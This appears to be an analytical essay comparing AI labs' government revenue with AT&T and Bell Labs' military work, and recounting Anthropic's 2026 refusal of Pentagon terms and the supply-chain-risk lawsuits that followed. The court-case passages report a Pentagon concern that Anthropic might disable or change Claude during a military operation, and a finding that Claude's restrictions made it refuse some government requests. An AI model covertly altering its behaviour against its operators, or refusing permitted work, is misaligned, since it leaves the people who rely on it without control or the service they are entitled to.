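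War work had delayed the project. Bell Labs started looking for such an amplifier in 1936, but from 1939 it moved the people involved to other tasks, and they did not resume until 1945, according to IEEE-USA InSight. But wartime radar research also taught scientists how to purify silicon and germanium, the materials they needed. John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer, later said that without those advances nobody would have "stood a ghost of a chance of making a transistor" (quoted in Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*).

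In June 1948, before announcing the transistor, Bell Labs showed it privately to senior military researchers. The company had paid for the invention itself, but Kelly and other managers feared that the government would classify it and keep it out of civilian products. They held the demonstration partly to find out whether that would happen. William Shockley, who led the research group, asked an Army scientist whether a rival team at Purdue University, which the Army was funding, had already made the same discovery and had it classified top secret. The scientist said it had not, and the military let Bell Labs publish.

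The military spent large sums afterwards. The armed forces began supporting Bell's transistor research, and by 1953 the Defense Department was paying for trial production lines at AT&T and four other companies. Defense money also helped build a large Western Electric transistor factory in Pennsylvania. At first the department cared more about producing transistors in quantity than about new research, but by 1959 research and development accounted for more than 80% of federal spending on semiconductor technology at the companies involved. Across the industry, federal money paid for nearly a quarter of semiconductor research and development in the late 1950s, though Bell's own share may have differed.

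The armed forces were also the best early customers, because they would pay far more than the price of a vacuum tube for a smaller, tougher replacement. The military provided almost half of all transistor revenue in 1953–55, according to *When Bell Labs hosted a symposium in 1951 about the transistors* (2019), a blogger's notes on a history of the invention. The transistor business therefore depended heavily on the government for a few years, even though AT&T as a whole did not.

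Military officials also influenced who learned about the technology. At their request, Bell Labs kept a powerful method of purifying germanium secret for almost two years, according to the same notes. But the services wanted more companies to be able to make transistors. Of the 301 people at a Bell Labs symposium in September 1951, 121 were military personnel, and the armed forces then paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. In April 1952, 40 companies that had each paid a $25,000 license fee sent engineers to learn how to make the devices, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*.

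Military money therefore sped up manufacturing and affected what Bell Labs could publish and when. It did not set the original aim of the research or replace it with a military one. Bell Laboratories Record (1958), the laboratory's own magazine, still presented the transistor as the center of a new communications technology, although a telephone company had good reason to stress telephones in its magazine.

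An antitrust suit that the Justice Department filed against AT&T in 1949 had at least as much effect on what the company did with the transistor. Mowery writes that AT&T, with its existence under threat, was reluctant to start a business selling transistors, and that it may have avoided high license fees so as not to draw attention to its market power. Jack Morton, who led the development program, also wanted to share the technology so that Bell could use improvements made elsewhere. Texas Instruments produced the first commercially successful transistor in 1954.

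### Running a nuclear weapons laboratory without profit

Sandia Laboratory, in New Mexico, did the engineering that turned nuclear explosives into usable bombs. In May 1949 President Truman asked AT&T to take it over, calling the job an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, began running Sandia that November. The government reimbursed the costs, but AT&T took no profit or management fee, and the arrangement lasted until 1993.

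Profit on the contract cannot explain why AT&T did this work, because it was reimbursed only for its expenses while lending out managers and engineers it could have used elsewhere. Nor did it need the work to keep a factory busy, as a bomber maker might have. If companies took military work only because the government was their main customer, AT&T should have found it easy to decline, since so few of its sales were military.

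Indirect benefits are harder to rule out. Truman's request came four months after the antitrust suit, which sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, told the government that the suit would break up the combination of research, manufacturing and operating experience that made AT&T suitable for Sandia. But AT&T took the job without getting the suit dropped, and the case went on for almost seven more years.

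The length of the arrangement also suggests that it was not a simple bargain. The antitrust case ended in 1956 with a settlement that kept the telephone monopoly intact, confined AT&T largely to communications and made it license its patents. AT&T ran Sandia for another 37 years, the last nine of them after the government had broken up the monopoly, when the company had little left to protect by doing military work. Habit, pride and a sense of duty are more plausible reasons for the later years, and they may have mattered from the start.

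### Was AT&T protecting its monopoly?

Gertner believes military work helped AT&T politically. Kelly spent half his working hours on military and government affairs, and according to Gertner the contracts gave the company "strong allies within the government". Matthews credits those allies with helping AT&T get through the antitrust suit. According to Morven's exhibit, the company could also answer critics of its monopoly during the Second World War by proving itself indispensable.

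AT&T had good reason to want allies. In 1913 it avoided a breakup by promising not to buy its direct competitors. In 1918 the government took over the whole telephone system and ran it through the Post Office. AT&T's executives kept their jobs, and the government compensated shareholders generously and approved dozens of mergers that strengthened the company. Even so, people at AT&T now knew that the government could take control of the network.

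The history can also support a second reading, in which AT&T used military work to defend its independence. An agency that relies on a company for radar, missiles and nuclear weapons has reasons to protect it, so the work gave AT&T some power over the government. This is one of Emerson's ways for a weaker party to narrow the gap in power. AT&T could find the work worthwhile for this reason without depending on the Pentagon financially.

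The 1949 antitrust suit cannot have started the cooperation, because the laboratory's largest shift to military work came years earlier. Its wartime work is weak evidence of any motive peculiar to AT&T, since companies of every kind turned to war production. Its peacetime work needs more explanation. One history, *ABM R & D at Bell Labs*, describes a succession of missile defense projects at the laboratory, from the Nike II study to the Safeguard system. These continued long after the 1956 settlement had removed the immediate threat of a breakup.

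AT&T preferred to explain its military work as patriotism. Bell Telephone System's wartime advertisement *Service to the nation in peace and war* takes its title from a monument in the lobby of the company's New York headquarters, and in it the company pledges to serve the nation. An advertisement is poor evidence of a motive, particularly from a monopoly that needed public goodwill. AT&T's work at Sandia is better evidence, because the company gave up a profit there for more than four decades.

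Technical interest probably made the work easier to accept, since radar and missile guidance used much of the same electronics as long-distance telephony. But Bell Labs did not let its scientists follow every interesting problem. In 1932 one of them, Karl Jansky, discovered that some radio static came from interstellar space, and management stopped him from pursuing it because astronomy was outside the laboratory's field. Missile defense was not telephone work either, but Bell Labs may have accepted it simply because the Army paid for it, whereas the laboratory would have had to fund the astronomy itself. Even with Army funding, AT&T still had to decide to assign scarce engineers to missiles.

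No single motive explains all of Bell Labs' military work, and the political motive is the hardest to measure. AT&T rarely had to choose in public between a government demand and its own interests, so there are few refusals or forced concessions to examine. Its long cooperation shows that a company can work closely with the military without needing the money, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could have forced AT&T to do military work.

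### What happened when the monopoly ended

The government's power over the telephone business became plain in 1984, when a second antitrust case broke up AT&T. The company lost its local telephone companies and had to compete for long-distance customers. Bell Labs stayed with AT&T, but about 3,000 of its 22,000 employees formed the core of a new organization serving the separated local companies.

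Accounts of the damage differ. Gertner says the breakup "substantially curtailed" funding for research. Noll, who studied the effects for the National Science Foundation a few years later, found that overall funding and staff for research and development had held up well, but also saw reasons to worry about the future. Both can be right, because most of the money had always gone to development. Long-term research suffered later, when Arno Penzias, the head of research, reorganized the laboratory in 1990 around the more immediate needs of the business. *Invention & Technology* dates the end of university-style research there to that change.

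Ending AT&T's monopoly changed who its customers were, what it could charge them and how far ahead its scientists could plan. Canceling every military contract could not have had these effects.

No AI lab holds a legal monopoly of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic sell in a market where customers can switch to a rival, and no regulator guarantees them a return on their research. The government therefore cannot threaten to take away a protected market, as it could with AT&T. AT&T could also assign Bell Labs engineers to missiles without losing telephone customers to a rival. An AI lab that put 40% of its development budget into military projects at cost could fall behind its competitors within months, so it would have stronger commercial reasons than AT&T had to refuse such work.

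## How large is government income beside the AI labs' sales and investment?

Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). OpenAI's public contracts are also tiny compared with its sales. Investors put more than $100 billion into each company in 2026. By comparison, AT&T's military orders equaled about 4% of its sales in 1962.

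### The Pentagon awards of 2025

The Pentagon hired all four leading American labs within a month. OpenAI's agreement began on June 16, 2025. On July 14 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and said each of the four contracts had a $200 million ceiling. The office wanted the labs to help it develop "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, for fighting, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). xAI announced its contract the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

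If the Pentagon paid the maximum on every contract, the four companies would receive $800 million in total. At signing, it committed 1% of that, or about $2 million to each company.

| Company | Start | Ceiling | Sum committed | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $200 million | about $2.0 million | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | $200 million | about $2.0 million | August 2025 |
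| Google | July 2025 | $200 million | about $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| xAI | July 2025 | $200 million | about $2.0 million | July 2025 |

The xAI row relies on an inference because the fourth award went to a company called AIQ Phase LLC, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase, since the Pentagon named only four winners, the award's terms match the others, and its contract number comes directly after Anthropic's.

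OpenAI's record, the most recent, suggests that the ceilings are a poor guide to what the Pentagon planned to spend. The Pentagon extended the agreement by a year beyond its original end date of June 2026. Its listed value rose by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon may have added money to the other three agreements after the dates in the table, or to OpenAI's after March.

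OpenAI received more from a much less publicized contract with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. In October 2025, the command committed $3.5 million for one year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. The two contracts total $5.5 million, or 0.04% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the time.

The awards also gave the Pentagon little of the supervision it had over Cold War contractors. The labs' agreements pay a fixed amount, and HigherGov lists Anthropic's as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards. A lab on these terms has little reason to show the Pentagon its accounts or organize its research around the Pentagon's rules.

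### Almost free for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to agencies at the same price a few days earlier. Google charged $0.47, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*, for a package that included cloud services as well as AI (GSA, 2025). xAI then charged $0.42 per agency, so it would have received $168 if 400 agencies had signed up. GSA (2025) described that deal as having the lowest price and longest term so far.

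The labs made these offers for something other than immediate income, perhaps hoping that officials would get used to their products and pay full price later, or that government use would reassure other customers. Either way, the labs were paying to make agencies depend on them. A weapons maker in the 1960s could not have afforded to give its bombers away, because it had no other business to cover the cost.

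Full-price office subscriptions would add little to the labs' revenue. The federal government has roughly two million civilian employees. If it bought every one of them a $30-a-month subscription from the same lab, that lab would receive about $720 million a year, equal to 1.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in October 2026 or 0.9% of Anthropic's.

AI agents could cost far more than subscriptions, because they can run for hours and labs usually charge for the computing they use. Usage charges made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A government agency that used thousands of agents for software or intelligence analysis could therefore become a large customer without hiring anyone.

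### Sales and investment

Even without any cut in government contracts, their share of the labs' income would have fallen quickly, because sales to everyone else grew so fast. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI. By October 2026 it was $50 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The same $200 million contract ceiling equaled 1.5% of the first figure and 0.4% of the second. A contract that paid the full $200 million evenly over two years would bring in $100 million a year, or half those percentages. Anthropic, with a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, takes in $200 million in about 22 hours.

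The table sets what is known about government income beside revenue and capital. "Committed" covers only the public awards described above.

| Lab and period | Government income | Revenue | Private capital raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $5.5 million committed | $13 billion run rate in August | round of up to $40 billion |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | no published total | $50 billion run rate in October | $122 billion |
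| Anthropic, 2025 | $2 million committed | $9 billion run rate at year's end | at least $16.5 billion |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | under 1% of revenue | $81 billion run rate in October | at least $146 billion |
| Google, 2025 | $2 million committed, plus cloud sales | over $400 billion for its parent, Alphabet | mostly uses Alphabet's own profits |
| xAI, 2025 | $2 million committed | about $0.4 billion a year, at the third quarter's pace | $10 billion, half of it loans |
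| xAI, late 2026 | part of SpaceX's | part of SpaceX's | $20 billion in January |

The two largest run rates are not quite comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI count partner sales differently. Mills gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's run rate would be about $70 billion if counted roughly Anthropic's way, which would lower the $200 million ceiling from 0.4% to 0.3% of revenue. Anthropic extrapolates its run rate from 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, and it warns that outsiders have not verified the data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). But its recorded revenue also grew quickly,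 from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. That increase of $5.2 billion equals 26 of the Pentagon contracts at their full value.

Losing its government contracts would have cost Anthropic little. It had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. If the 1% limit held for those months, its government contracts brought in at most $163 million. Without them, and with no savings on costs, the operating loss would have been at most $856 million. That increase would have been noticeable, but it equals at most about two days' revenue.

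xAI was in a different position in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company took in $107 million in the third quarter, or about $430 million a year at that pace. A Pentagon contract that paid $100 million a year would have equaled almost a quarter of this. Had the government spent the full ceiling, it could have become one of xAI's most important customers, but the $2 million it committed was less than half a percent of xAI's annual sales.

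Investors have provided far more money than the Pentagon. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (AlgeriaTech). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*) and another $81 billion, coincidentally the same figure as its run rate, in its November IPO (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Anthropic's two sums total 730 times the Pentagon contract's ceiling.

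Capital is not income, and a lab cannot raise $146 billion every year. But investors now pay for the labs' research and computing, much as the government used to pay for weapons makers' research and equipment. Anthropic needs the money, since it lost $42 billion in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Without a $34 billion accounting charge, the loss was about $8 billion. Anthropic also reported a net loss for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026).

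Investors can change their minds quickly. In October, after news that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion rather than about $70 billion, the Nasdaq fell 1.25%, and shares in several of OpenAI's chip and computing suppliers fell further. A lab that needs new capital therefore has to worry much more about investors' opinion than about any government contract, particularly since it has promised to pay for computing years in advance.

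### Government money that arrives through other companies

Some government money reaches the labs outside their direct contracts. The Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to CDAO's announcement of the four awards, military commands could also use AI models through Ask Sage, a company that runs a shared service for the Army, and the wider department could use models built into its data platforms, such as the Maven Smart System.

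If an agency pays Palantir for software that includes Claude, the money reaches Anthropic as a payment from another company. Anthropic's figure of less than 1% refers to government agency contracts and may not include that payment. A weapons maker that buys coding tools for a Pentagon project is also a private customer spending government money. Weidenbaum found the same problem with subcontracts in the 1960s.

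Indirect sales could well be several times larger than Anthropic's direct government contracts, but they are very unlikely to bring the government's share of Anthropic's revenue anywhere near Lockheed's. Government money from all routes would have to total about $4 billion a year to reach 5% of Anthropic's run rate. The US government paid Palantir less than half that amount in 2025 for everything it bought, and Claude was only one component of what Palantir sold.

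Sales to Pentagon contractors give the government influence that its direct contracts with the labs don't. Canceling the Pentagon's own contract would not by itself stop a bank from buying Claude, but the Pentagon can also forbid its contractors to use Claude, as it tried to do in 2026. Anthropic then told a court that it could lose far more than its $200 million Pentagon contract.

Google's AI sales to the government are harder to isolate because it sells AI together with storage and computing. In January 2026 its government subsidiary won a military cloud order worth up to $7.6 million over three years, according to HigherGov. That was nearly four times the sum the Pentagon had committed under Google's AI agreement. The order came through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a program in which Google competes with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for up to $9 billion over several years.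 Even if Google won all of it, that would equal about 2% of one year's revenue at Alphabet.

### Classified contracts

Public databases do not list every secret contract. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified military use in February 2026, and the Pentagon also made a deal to run xAI's chatbot, Grok, on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Either agreement could be worth far more than the public awards. Adding up public contracts therefore gives only a minimum for OpenAI's government income.

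Secrecy is less of a problem for Anthropic. The company told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue. That figure should include classified work, because companies record income from a classified contract in their accounts even when the contract's purpose is secret. Anthropic would also risk a lawsuit if the figure were badly wrong.

*When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts the government's share of revenue higher, at 2% for Anthropic and 5% for OpenAI. Anthropic's own figure is more reliable for that company. For OpenAI, 5% of the October run rate would be $2.5 billion a year, more than 450 times the $5.5 million in public commitments from 2025. Secret contracts and sales through other companies could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Even at 5%, OpenAI's government share would be about the same as AT&T's in 1962 and far below any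 specialized weapons maker's.

### Palantir and SpaceX

Palantir shows that a software company can depend heavily on government customers. In 2025, the US government provided about $1.9 billion of its revenue of about $4.5 billion. That 41% share is enough to put Palantir in Platt's "highly exposed" class with Litton and Rockwell. Including other governments, the share was a little over half. Palantir first sold to intelligence agencies and built its commercial business later, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold mainly to the public and to companies from the start.

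The two labs' much larger sales explain a good deal of the difference. If Anthropic took over all of the US government business that Palantir depends on and kept its own commercial sales, the government's share of its sales would rise by only about two percentage points.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so a lab with few government sales now belongs to a company that launches astronauts, spy satellites and military communications satellites for the US government. SpaceX told investors in its stock market listing prospectus that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said in June 2025 that he expected revenue of about $15.5 billion that year, including about $1.1 billion, or 7%, from NASA. The total government share is higher because the military is also a large customer, but it is still well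 below Lockheed's, since SpaceX earns most of its revenue from its Starlink internet service.

xAI's merger with SpaceX reverses the situation at General Electric, where a division that depended on the Pentagon belonged to a parent that did not. Officials who want something from xAI can now threaten SpaceX's launch contracts, which are worth far more than anything the government buys from xAI. A low government share at xAI is therefore a poor guide to how well its managers could resist such pressure.

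SpaceX also has unusual power over the government. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which NASA uses to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Neither carried out his threat. NASA had few good alternatives to Dragon, so canceling the contracts would have hurt the government as well as SpaceX. This protection comes from the rocket business, though, and agencies can replace Grok with another chatbot much more easily than NASA can replace Dragon.

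### How much would the government have to spend?

To judge how far the labs are from the position of a defense contractor, we can work out how much government income would produce a given share. Let *g* be a lab's yearly income from government and *c* its income from everyone else. The government share *s* is

s = g / (g + c)

Solving for *g* gives

g = sc / (1 − s)

Suppose Anthropic keeps $81 billion a year in commercial sales, and the government wants to supply a quarter of its total income. The government would have to buy 0.25 × 81 / 0.75 = $27 billion a year. It might seem that a quarter of $81 billion, about $20 billion, would be enough. But government purchases also increase the total, so $20 billion would supply only a fifth of it. (The calculation treats the whole run rate as commercial. Taking out the government's part, which is less than 1%, would barely change the answer.)

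| Government share to match | Needed at OpenAI, beside $50 billion | Needed at Anthropic, beside $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (AT&T, 1962) | $2.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 25% | $16.7 billion | $27 billion |
| 41% (Palantir, 2025) | $35 billion | $56 billion |
| 72% (Lockheed Martin, 2025) | $129 billion | $208 billion |

The sums rise steeply because each extra government dollar raises the share by less as the share grows. If the government bought as much from Anthropic as it did from Lockheed Martin in 2025, about $54 billion, it would provide 40% of Anthropic's income, still a little less than its share of Palantir's.

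The Pentagon could not pay a single lab $27 billion from the money it now sets aside for AI. It asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026, about half as much, and a large part of that was for drones and other vehicles.

The Pentagon requested close to $1 trillion for 2026, so $27 billion would be less than 3% of its budget. Lockheed Martin's largest program, the F-35, brings in about $20 billion a year, including sales to allies. If a government came to see AI models as its most important weapon, it could spend more than that on them. Congress would have to agree, and other programs might have to shrink, but the United States has paid for military projects of this size before.

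Even then, a 25% share would place Anthropic near United Technologies and Westinghouse, which Platt classed as only "moderately exposed" in his 1991 study. The government spending needed to reach that share also rises with Anthropic's commercial sales. If those sales doubled again, the government would need to spend $54 billion a year to supply a quarter of Anthropic's income. At the end of 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion, $3 billion would have been enough.

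### What if commercial sales fell?

The labs' commercial income is less secure than its size suggests. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without any long-term commitment from customers, according to Franzen. A company that pays for usage can use less, and might do so if a rival offers a better or cheaper model. Krudy quotes an investment manager who thought Anthropic's opening valuation was too high, partly because nobody knows how well the company can protect its business from competitors.

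But commercial sales would have to fall enormously for that alone to make the government a main customer. Suppose government contracts bring Anthropic $810 million a year, the most that the 1% limit allows at its current run rate. If commercial sales fell by half, the government share would rise from 1% to 2%. If they fell by 90%, it would be about 9%. For the share to reach 25%, commercial sales would have to fall by 97%, to about $2.4 billion. Long before then, Anthropic would be unable to pay for its computing and would need new investors or a rescue far more than its existing government contracts.

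A more plausible route to government dependence is a moderate rise in government purchases together with a severe fall in commercial sales. If Anthropic's commercial sales dropped to $20 billion and the government spent $6.7 billion a year on its products, the government would supply a quarter of its income. The $6.7 billion is about half of the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon could conceivably spend that much on one supplier. Anthropic's bargaining position would also be much worse than the share alone suggests, because a company losing customers has fewer alternatives and less time to find them.

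The 2025 agreements are poor evidence for the claim in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that defense money is steadier than commercial income. The Pentagon committed only $2 million to each lab at signing, and it broke with Anthropic about seven months after hiring the company. To give a lab real protection from a commercial slump, the government would have to commit billions of dollars for several years, which would also give it much more power over the lab.

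Anthropic gets almost all of its revenue from commercial customers and partners, but the company warned investors in its prospectus that the government's attitude toward it could affect those relationships.

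## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and its revenue kept rising steeply, which fits the revenue objection. But its executives also expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars, many times what the Pentagon was paying it.

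This case is the most direct test of the objection. AT&T rarely refused a government demand in public, so its history provides little evidence about the consequences of refusing. Anthropic refused openly, and the lawsuits that followed made much of the correspondence public.

### The demand and the refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the military's terms of use were looser than the public's. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire on it by itself.

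In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

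Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was mostly about who would decide how the military could use the AI. A ban on something the Pentagon has no plans to do has little effect today, but it gives a private company a say over what the military may do later. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on this ground, arguing that when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do with it.

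Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

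Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

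On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. But the next day Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach an agreement, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What the two laws allow

Both laws let officials keep risky technology out of government systems, but they define the risk differently. Congress passed the first, section 3252, after concerns in 2010 that a globalized technology industry left the military open to attack. The second, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

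| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it against a supplier | the defense secretary | the head of an agency |
| The risk it covers | an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Whom it binds | the Pentagon, and contractors supplying technology for its national security systems | the agency, and contractors in their work for it |
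| Where a supplier can challenge it | a federal district court | only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | won on August 27 | lost on September 25 |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though the agency can delay this in urgent cases.

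Neither law goes nearly as far as Hegseth's post. An aircraft maker might use Claude in software it supplies to the Pentagon, in software for airlines, and in its own payroll office. The Pentagon can use these laws to get Claude out of the military software. Hegseth's post would have forbidden all three uses, because each involves paying Anthropic.

In court, the government did not defend the broader ban and conceded that no statute authorized it. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. Under section 3252, a contractor could use an ordinary Claude license to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon might forbid this by other means. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion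 for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* told contractors in April that Hegseth's statement had no legal effect and that the remaining ban covered only Pentagon work on certain systems.

But Hegseth never formally withdrew the post. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by quietly denying new work to companies that ignored it. A contractor that lost a bid would have trouble proving that its use of Claude was the reason.

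### How the Pentagon won one case and lost the other

The Pentagon based both designations mainly on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines. He also cited the company's contract demands, its statements to the press, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about a use of Claude in a military operation. News reports in the court record linked the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding.

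Lin rejected nearly all of this. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the military's systems, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, whose inner workings are equally hard to inspect. Lin concluded that an openly stated contract term was not the kind of covert attack that section 3252 covers.

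The judge also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She reasoned that officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or told the company a day after the designation that a deal was close. Her ruling covered both the Pentagon's actions and eight civilian agencies' orders to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means and buy from someone else.

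Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one case, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The dispute over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

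The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives did not matter. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas gave both words their plain meanings, reading "manipulate" as to arrange or control something skillfully and "deny" as to decline to grant it. On that reading, the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also said Hegseth did not have to investigate each contractor's use of Claude before excluding it, because that would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

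Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" in light of the words listed with it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought these words and the law's history pointed to hostile people acting by deception. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her description of the covered acts as "intentionally subversive". A supplier that states its restrictions in the contract and then enforces them is not committing such acts.

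Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would count as a security risk whenever the Pentagon found those limits unreasonable. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to give in to Hegseth or risk the same label.

The majority's reading of the law would make it hard for a software company to keep any usage limit that the Pentagon disliked. Henderson's reading would prevent an agency from using this law against a supplier whose honest restrictions might still cause a failure in combat. The agency could stop buying the product, but Claude might still reach it inside another company's software. The government raised this subcontractor problem in the California case, and Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already have ways to deal with it. If she is right, Henderson's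 reading would limit the Pentagon much less than the majority's would limit suppliers.

The two rulings are partly compatible because the 2018 law does not require the risk to come from an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept hiring it, and that officials acted only when the company rejected the contract term. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a security risk, and that the threats began only after the dispute became public. Henderson did not decide the free speech question because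 she thought the law did not authorize the designation.

The timing doesn't show who is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the contract term and criticized the government's position. Michael's memo is stronger evidence for Lin's case. Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", which would be odd to mention if only the contract mattered.

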